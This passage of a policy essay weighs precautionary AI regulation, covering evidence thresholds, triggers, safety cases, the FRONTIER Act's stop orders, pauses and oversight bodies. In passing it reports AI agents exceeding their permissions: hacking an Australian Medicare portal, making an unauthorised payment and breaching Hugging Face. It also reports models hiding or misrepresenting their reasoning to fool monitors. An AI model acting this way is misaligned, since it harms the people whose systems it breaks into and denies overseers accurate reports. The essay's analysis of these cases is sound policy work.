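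Even the lowest tournament estimate would exceed a typical minimum probability for taking a risk seriously. A 0.01% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity gives the average person a one-in-100,000 chance of dying in it. That is ten times the one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk that US regulators have often treated as negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the 0.01% estimate, but anyone who wants to ignore the danger needs good evidence that the true probability is far lower.

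Passing only means that a government should take the danger seriously. It may still lack enough evidence for a costly restriction.

### The evidence dilemma

AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. This creates the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, which is worst for the gravest dangers. Researchers have robust data on AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses, but for future capabilities they depend on models, laboratory studies and theory. The UN's scientific panel similarly warned in July 2026 that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

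Researchers disagree about what governments should do while evidence about AI's risks is incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), want scientific understanding to guide regulation, so that governments don't burden useful technology with rules that miss the real risks. They ask, for example, how much more harm people could do with a model than they already could with a search engine.

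Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof systematically favours delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies put off regulation partly by calling for more evidence. The available evidence on AI is skewed because companies control access to their models and some harms are much easier to measure than others.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped write the 2026 safety review, and Narayanan advised on it. Bommasani and colleagues also want laws that produce evidence, such as transparency requirements and monitoring for harm. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals of this kind, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Such rules can be justified on weaker evidence than a ban, because they help even if the danger is small. The public knows about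 OpenAI's 19 cases largely because OpenAI chose to publish them, and voluntary disclosure is a poor basis for deciding whether more evidence is needed.

The main disagreement is over whether to impose substantive restrictions while the evidence is incomplete. Casper and colleagues are right that waiting for more evidence is not a neutral position, but the history of tobacco does not show that every call for evidence is a delaying tactic. Tobacco companies were disputing a link between smoking and disease that epidemiologists had already found in patients, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers.

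### False alarms and missed dangers

How much evidence a restriction needs depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. The 7.5% threshold in the earlier example reflects a loss of 80 from restricting safe AI and of 990 from failing to restrict dangerous AI. If another safeguard gave the same protection with a loss of 8 instead of 80, the threshold would fall to 0.8%. But if it gave only a tenth of the protection, the threshold would return to 7.5%. A smaller loss therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence only if the safeguard still gives enough protection.

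Governments have a further reason to worry about missing a danger, because they take risks on behalf of other people. Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that when we don't know how much risk someone would accept, we should take a risk for them only if every reasonable person would take it. Under one cautious weighting Buchak uses, the 7.5% threshold falls to about 3.8%. This approach still counts the downsides of a precaution, which a strong precautionary principle does not.

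False alarms can also crowd out other work. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that predictions of extinction, like predictions of limitless progress, narrow the range of policies governments consider.

To find out how common false alarms are, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013), writing in the European Environment Agency's second study of late lessons, searched the literature for cases that critics had called false alarms and found 88. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated as a precaution and later evidence showed that the regulation was unnecessary. Only four cases met this test: the US response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. Most of the others turned out to be real dangers, unresolved questions, alarms that never led to regulation,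 or cases in which reducing one risk increased another.

The review drew its 88 cases from critics' accusations rather than from a sample of precautionary rules, so the four false alarms it found don't give an error rate for precaution. Some unresolved cases may yet prove to be false alarms. The definition of a false alarm also leaves out excessive regulation of a small but real danger, which is often what critics mean. And a ban can keep mistakes from being discovered, since people stop studying a product that nobody is allowed to sell. The review does refute the claim that history is full of well-documented false alarms.

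But its lessons may not carry over to AI, because most of the agency's cases concern health, chemicals and the environment, where researchers can often compare people with different exposures and regulators can sometimes point to a substitute. A restriction on general-purpose AI would affect medicine, software and education at once, so a false alarm could do far more harm than a needless ban on a sweetener, though a missed danger could also be far worse than asbestos.

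AI has also had at least one plausible false alarm. In 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing the largest GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm because it was short and affected only one model. A ten-year halt on larger models would do much more harm if it were mistaken, so it would need much better evidence to justify it.

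## Techniques of precaution: triggers, proof of safety and pauses

Governments that take a danger from AI seriously have many options between doing nothing and halting development for ten years. They can choose a warning sign that triggers safeguards, order a developer to stop, or require developers to show that a model is safe before release. They can also temporarily ban a kind of work, or prepare for a disaster whatever its cause. When evidence is missing, some of these techniques favour the developer and others favour caution.

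| Technique | What it requires | Who bears the burden of proof | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measurable warning sign | Usually whoever says a model has reached it | Dangers the sign does not track |
| Stop order | Officials who learn of the danger in time | The government | Slow or undetected dangers |
| Safety case | A stated standard and a competent reviewer | The developer | Hazards nobody thought of |
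| Staged release | Monitoring, and a way to withdraw the model | The developer, at each stage | Rare harms, and harms before release |
| Approval regulation | Agreed tests and a well-defined product | The developer | Dangers during development |
| Pause or ban | A definition of the forbidden work, and a way to detect it | Depends on how the pause ends | Work outside the definition or the country |
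| Preparedness | Staff, legal powers and practice | Nobody | Disasters that leave no time to respond |

### Four kinds of trigger

Training computation is the easiest trigger to check. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of weights a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in California's law. Yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, rivalled one of OpenAI's best models in mathematics and programming.

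The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill on frontier models, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. They might need to raise it if cheaper hardware brought harmless models above it, but better algorithms could also make models below it dangerous. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using computation only as a first filter for identifying models that deserve closer study.

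Capability triggers are tied more directly to the danger. A company might test whether novices who use its model get further with a virology experiment than novices who use a search engine. Such trials take time and can only begin once the model exists, when a thief could already steal it. They can also underestimate a model's abilities, which depend on the tools and instructions people give it.

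Nuclear regulators set limits on risk itself. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that US operators must show that the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000. At that limit, 100 reactors would average one damaged core per century. Engineers can calculate such figures from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has equivalent data for AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, therefore suggest that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability triggers.

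Incidents are the hardest evidence to dispute, but they may come too late. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, US aviation officials estimated that without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. They let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Regulators grounded it only after a second crash killed 157 people the following March.

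An incident trigger can also cover near misses. The FRONTIER Act's list of reportable incidents includes the theft of a model's weights and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured. But a developer must first notice the incident, and OpenAI took three months to discover that its agent had made an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment.

### If-then commitments

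An if-then commitment ties a trigger to a particular response. For example, if a model can give novices substantial help with a biological weapon, its developer must protect the weights from theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. People who disagree about when models will have this capability can still agree on the rule. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests in such a scheme as tripwires rather than forecasts.

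The best-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic introduced in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if a model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the company had added the required safeguards and completed a further assessment.

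In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A policy that requires safeguards unless tests rule out a danger puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the policy required them only after tests demonstrated the danger, a poor test would make release easier.

### Missed and softened triggers

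A developer can miss a trigger by testing too rarely. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the developer tests for it every six. A model just below the trigger at one test could reach 2.8 times that level by the next. The developer could allow for this by setting the trigger at about a third of the level it fears, but it would have more false alarms.

People may also disagree about whether a model has reached the trigger. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish substantially different thresholds and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. They add that such disputes have blocked joint action in climate negotiations.

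A trigger fails if the developer weakens the response it requires, even if everyone sees the warning sign. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. TIME reported that the company had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Anthropic (2026) said the new version reinforced what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

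The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. It provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review, and an appendix sets out commitments relating to competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also addresses competition, allowing the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly.

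Kaplan's argument is reasonable for a single company, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But if every developer's commitments depend on what its rivals do, one defection can release all the developers from theirs. The commitments are therefore weakest when competition is most intense, which is also when safeguards are most likely to slip.

A voluntary agreement among the main developers could reduce this problem, but only if they kept to it. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

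Legislation could make the commitments binding. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to follow their published safety frameworks and meet federal minimum requirements. But they could still weaken any part of a framework that exceeded those minimums if they published a justification within 30 days.

### Stop orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would also let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers training and internal use as well as release, so the government could act before a dangerous model reaches the public. An independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that assesses a developer's safety measures, might warn of the risk, but the Secretary could act without waiting for a warning.

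| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger | The verifier refers the case to the Secretary |
| Day 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order on the developer |
| By day 10 | The developer may apply for a hearing |
| Within 30 days of the application | The Secretary holds the hearing and decides |
| By day 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has already replaced it |
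| Up to 90 days after a final order | The final order ends, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding and renews it |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. If the developer requests a hearing, the government must show there that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Otherwise, the Secretary can issue a final order based on a written finding, without a hearing.

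The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect, and cannot repeat a provisional order unless the facts are materially different. If the developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order. Missing that deadline could end the government's power to stop the model, even if the danger has not changed.

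Developers also have grounds for complaint. The Secretary who issued the order decides the outcome of the hearing, and courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. A company could lose more than six weeks of work before it reached a judge. This seems justified if the danger is really imminent, but it gives the Secretary considerable power over a company that the government dislikes.

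Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so ignoring a 90-day order throughout could cost $900 million for a single continuing violation. A very rich company might pay that to stay ahead of a rival. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

An order would apply to modified versions of the model and, unless it said otherwise, to later models trained largely on that model's outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. The bill requires verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller company's model might get less scrutiny.

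A harder problem is how the verifier should recognise the danger. The bill defines acceptable safety measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a form of cost–benefit analysis that depends on probabilities nobody can state reliably. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only single incidents, so the power would do little about dangers that accumulate slowly.

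The FRONTIER Act may change before any vote. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

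### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's argument that its system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators already have to make one. According to Behrens and Özcan, they must identify the hazards and show that they have reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If they decline to reduce a risk further, they must show that the cost of doing so would be out of proportion to the benefit. The regulator reviews each case, and operators must update it when they make significant changes.

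A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. A developer might claim that offering a model through its own servers will not give novices substantial help in making a pathogen. It might argue that the model knows too little to help much and that filters would block dangerous answers anyway. As evidence, it could present a trial in which novices with the unfiltered model did no better than novices with a search engine, and the results of experts' attempts to get past the filters.

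The reviewer then looks for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound. For example, the novices in the trial may have been less determined than a terrorist, or the experts may have had only a week to break the filters. Suppose each half of the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both halves fail is only 0.25%. But if there is a 2% chance of a shared flaw, such as a mistaken idea of how attackers would work, the chance that both fail is at least 2%. More evidence of the same kind would do little to reduce that chance.

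*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but that argument can no longer be used as models improve. Developers would then have to rely on controls or good behaviour, which are harder to demonstrate in a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

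A safety case can also become a defence of a conclusion everyone has already reached. In 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people preparing the case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake would be under similar pressure to assume its system was safe, so a reviewer needs enough expertise and independence to reject its case.

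### Staged release

By releasing a model in stages, a developer can gather evidence from real use while limiting any damage. The developer might start with its own staff and outside testers, then add selected customers, and then give the public access through its servers. Publishing the weights comes last, if at all, because the developer cannot undo it.

If a model completes n independent tasks at one stage without a serious failure, one can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious failure is below about 3/n. A trial of 10,000 tasks with no serious failures is therefore compatible with a rate of three in 10,000. At 100 million tasks a day, that rate would produce 30,000 serious failures daily.

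Even this calculation assumes that later users resemble the early ones. Selected customers are unlikely to include many terrorists, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that the safeguards would resist attack. Staged release is most useful against common, reversible harms, such as fraud or faulty software, and offers no protection against a model that escapes before the first stage begins.

### Approval before release

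Approval regulation makes the developer wait for permission. In the United States, a drug company must usually test a new medicine in three phases of human trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will consider approving it. In 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was poor. She did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

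In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell give four reasons to doubt that this system would suit frontier AI without major changes. They define approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments.

One problem is that regulators would struggle to define the product. A pill contains the same molecule whoever takes it, but a developer can retrain a model, and customers can connect it to new tools. Development would almost stop if every change needed approval, but without any further approval, the model in use might soon differ greatly from the one approved. The FDA partly addresses this by letting makers of AI-based medical devices get advance approval for a planned range of updates. This works for a device with a narrow purpose, but every significant change to a general-purpose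 model is harder to plan.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can measure whether patients develop liver damage, but nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with a frontier model. A government could respond by approving models against a few named dangers, such as help with pathogens, without certifying them as safe in general. It would then need to prevent companies from advertising the approval as proof of general safety.

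Their third objection is that AI risks can spread. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, whereas an AI model can harm people who never used it, and a dangerous one might escape during testing. Approval before sale would then come too late. Nuclear regulation is a better precedent, because operators need a licence to build a plant as well as to run it. A government could likewise require permission before a large training run, though it would have to decide before anyone could test the finished model.

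Finally, many organisations share responsibility for an AI system. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third deploy it in a hospital, so no single applicant controls the result. This objection is weaker for catastrophic risks that come from the original model, since only a few companies train frontier models, but it becomes stronger once a developer publishes the model's weights.

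Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI. They expect governments to learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better tests, which could overcome some of these difficulties. This is sensible, because an approval system depends on the quality of its tests. An agency that relied on poor tests might do harm by making people trust the approved models more than they should.

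### Moratoria, conditional pauses and bans

A general moratorium stops a broad class of work for a set time. In March 2023, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Like any rule that expires, a moratorium puts the burden of proof on people who want to extend it.

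An October 2025 statement organised by the same institute called for a conditional pause, prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This puts the burden of proof on people who want to go ahead. If they could never meet the conditions, the pause would amount to a permanent ban, so its supporters need to explain what evidence would satisfy them.

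Governments can also ban a single capability or line of research. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld new funding from experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while most other virology continued. A narrow ban blocks less research than a general one and is easier to justify on limited evidence. It is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because making a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking.

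A permanent ban is the most demanding measure, since governments must keep enforcing it after the original alarm has faded. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that AI accidents would create enough support for one. People might dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, and a large one might come too late. They propose drawing on anger over lost jobs instead, even if this means allowing rapid automation in the short run.

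That strategy would deliberately let workers suffer for a political result that might never come, and Sterri and Skjelbred accept that it is ethically dubious. It might also produce the wrong ban, because a labour movement would want to stop AI from replacing workers rather than prevent an AI takeover. Sterri and Skjelbred also warn that hostility to AI could halt research on making it safe, without which nobody could lift the ban safely.

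The effect of a pause depends on which activities it stops as well as how long it lasts. If governments banned only the deployment of new models, companies could continue their research in private. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that companies would then suddenly release much more capable systems when the ban ended. A pause in training could have a similar effect if chip production continued. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a one-year pause might end in one large jump. Keeping a limit on training after the pause and raising it gradually would reduce this danger.

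### Slowing down instead of stopping

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

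Anthropic has started waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also announced a delay of at least six weeks, though accounts differ on what it covers. Parekh describes a delay in pretraining the next model, the first and largest stage of its training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in release, which Amodei said the company could extend if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

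In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly does not help and the driver needs to stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach its most dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, and less if researchers kept working with the previous model. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

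The waits would help only if researchers used them to test each model and the company acted on the results. Anthropic fairly calls its 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step. Häggström's comparison assumes that nobody can see the edge at all. If testing provides some warning, slowing down can be worthwhile, but the less reliable the tests are, the stronger the case for stopping.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company may sincerely want a slowdown and still benefit if it keeps rivals behind. This is a good reason not to let the company design the rules, but it does not make limiting the pace of development a bad idea.

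### The request to pause cryptography research

A more limited pause came under discussion in December 2026. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* relayed a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The agency reportedly also asked them to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

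On 5 December, the companies responded with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that nobody can assume discoveries of weaknesses will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause by two American companies would mostly delay the defenders.

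The argument for a pause is that replacing cryptography takes a long time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers in 2016, published its first standards in 2024, and plans to retire the vulnerable methods by 2035. Criminals could therefore exploit a newly published attack for years. But slow replacement is also a reason to look for weaknesses early, because engineers cannot start replacing a method until they know it is weak.

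The value of a pause therefore depends largely on whether it would stop people from finding attacks or only from publishing them. Restricting access to the details while continuing the research keeps most of the defensive benefit. The NSA's request is harder to judge because the agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. It has a legitimate reason to fear disclosure, but also an interest in knowing about weaknesses unknown to others. A reviewer without that interest would be better placed to decide which findings to withhold and for how long.

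### Preparing without a forecast

Governments can also prepare for AI disasters without knowing which one will come. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues use this case to argue against planning for whichever crisis seems most likely. The UK's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge to be rarer than once in 100,000 years. Many of the most serious AI risks could fall outside those limits because nobody can estimate them.

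The alternative is capability-based planning, in which "capability" means something a government, rather than a model, can do. Planners imagine many different crises, work out what the government would need to do in each, and build the abilities that are useful in many of them or indispensable in the worst. Suppose a model copies itself from a laboratory to rented cloud computers. The government would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let officials order a shutdown. It can answer those questions without estimating how likely such an escape is.

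Mengesha and colleagues tried this method on four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid concentrating on familiar stories, they created eight scenarios for each kind by combining three yes-or-no features in every possible way. US planners had earlier drawn up 15 national emergency scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed the list of abilities they produced.

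In the pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highly under most of the decision rules the researchers tried. If that holds up, a government could start building these abilities before deciding how cautious to be. But they may have ranked highly mainly because they help a little with almost everything. The ranking changed when the researchers counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment met it in 32%.

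These results are tentative because the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, and no more than two people rated each one. The difference between kinds of crisis is still plausible. Governments already have public health agencies and computer emergency teams that could handle part of a biological attack or cyberattack, but they were much less ready for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them. In the scenario where the model escapes to rented computers, the legal power to order a shutdown would be useless if no agency had the job of noticing the escape.

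## The argument for a dedicated oversight body

Most precautionary techniques need somebody to operate them, whether by setting triggers, reviewing safety cases, receiving incident reports or ordering a developer to stop. Supporters of a dedicated oversight body want to give this work to a permanent organisation with its own experts.

An oversight body is standing if it has permanent staff and a continuing budget, so it is already at work when a crisis begins. It is dedicated if advanced AI is its main job, and independent if neither the companies it oversees nor the politicians in office can dictate its findings. A body can have some of these qualities without the others. Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash was independent, but it ended when he delivered his report. Britain's data protection regulator is standing and independent, but AI is only part of its work. Britain's AI Security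 Institute, which tests frontier models, is standing and dedicated but is part of a government department.

The argument for a body with all three qualities has five premises:

1. Developers would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, and they are racing each other, so they will invest too little in safety.
2. Outsiders cannot see what developers know about their models.
3. The technology changes faster than legislatures pass statutes, so somebody must keep adjusting the rules.
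4. Courts, legislatures and existing regulators cannot do this work.
5. A new body would do better than none.

Someone could accept that nobody is doing this work properly and still reject the conclusion, because a bad regulator might do more harm than no regulator.

### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the value US agencies would put on a million lives. The safeguard is worth $100 billion to society. But the company cannot lose more than its $1 trillion value, so the safeguard is worth at most $10 billion to its shareholders, who are better off if the company doesn't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

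Competition also discourages AI developers from spending time on safety, since rivals can use that time to catch up. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position.

Companies do have reasons to be careful. A developer whose model caused a disaster would lose customers, face lawsuits and pay more for insurance. Insurers can also act as inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sold inspections with its insurance. A similar insurer could refuse to cover an AI company with poor security.

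These pressures can work for harms that a company would survive. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion and that its insurance did not pay the full amount. A loss like that gives a company a strong reason to avoid another.

Liability and insurance are much weaker safeguards against catastrophes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover one. Lawyers fill such filings with everything that might go wrong, so the warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But the point about insurance is sound, because reinsurers, which insure the insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them, and most of it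 already backs other risks, such as hurricanes. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when it capped operators' liability because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose an escaped AI agent does $1 million of damage, and the court finds that it had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The developer would owe about $1 billion, which it could still pay, and so would face the cost of the risk before any disaster happened.

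Weil's proposal would improve developers' incentives even if governments also created an oversight body. But it cannot easily replace one, because somebody would have to discover a near miss and estimate how close it came to disaster. Each side in a lawsuit would hire experts to give very different estimates, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

### What developers know

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts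 of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

The sources were anonymous, and unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But the companies did not dispute the main point in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". If companies keep their best models for their own use, as some employees have suggested, a law that applies only when a model is released will not cover those models.

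A breach of an Australian government website shows how long such information can take to get out. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, although OpenAI later found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament:

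| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

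Australia's prime minister said OpenAI took "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

A legal duty to report incidents to a named body would mainly have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, and the nine days the news took to pass through the government. It would have done little about the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the breach. The company found it only by reviewing billions of past runs, so finding it earlier would have required better monitoring. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, which learned of the breach at the end of those nine days. An oversight body is of little use in such a case unless someone is required to report to it.

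Developers already publish test results and incident reports, and employees talk to the press, so one could argue that governments need a disclosure law rather than a new organisation. In September 2026, 20 organisations and several individuals exaggerated when they told the US Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. The public had learned a good deal about these models that summer, but most of it came from the companies themselves, and outsiders could not check whether it was complete.

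The letter therefore asked for mandatory, independent audits. Auditors need enough technical skill to notice what is missing from a company's account. They also sometimes need access to information that nobody should publish, such as a successful method for getting a model to help with a pathogen, and a disclosure law alone provides neither the skill nor the access.

Even a good auditor cannot learn from a developer what the developer doesn't know. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models now write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, and that the company says it may become less able to measure whether its models are behaving as intended. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to make companies reveal how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would help outsiders see where human staff have stopped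 checking the work.

### Rules that go out of date

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposes a central government regulator, gives some of the best evidence that fixed rules become outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. If that means a fivefold gain a year, a developer that needs 10^26 operations to reach some capability today will need only about 4 × 10^24 in two years, the length of one US Congress. Developers also update their models almost every week.

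Ball proposes regulating the companies that build frontier models instead of individual models. This would also cover a company's internal models and security practices, and legislators would not need to revise the rule whenever engineers found a more efficient way to train models. It would leave open which tests the companies should run and how secure their computers should be, and those requirements would still need regular revision.

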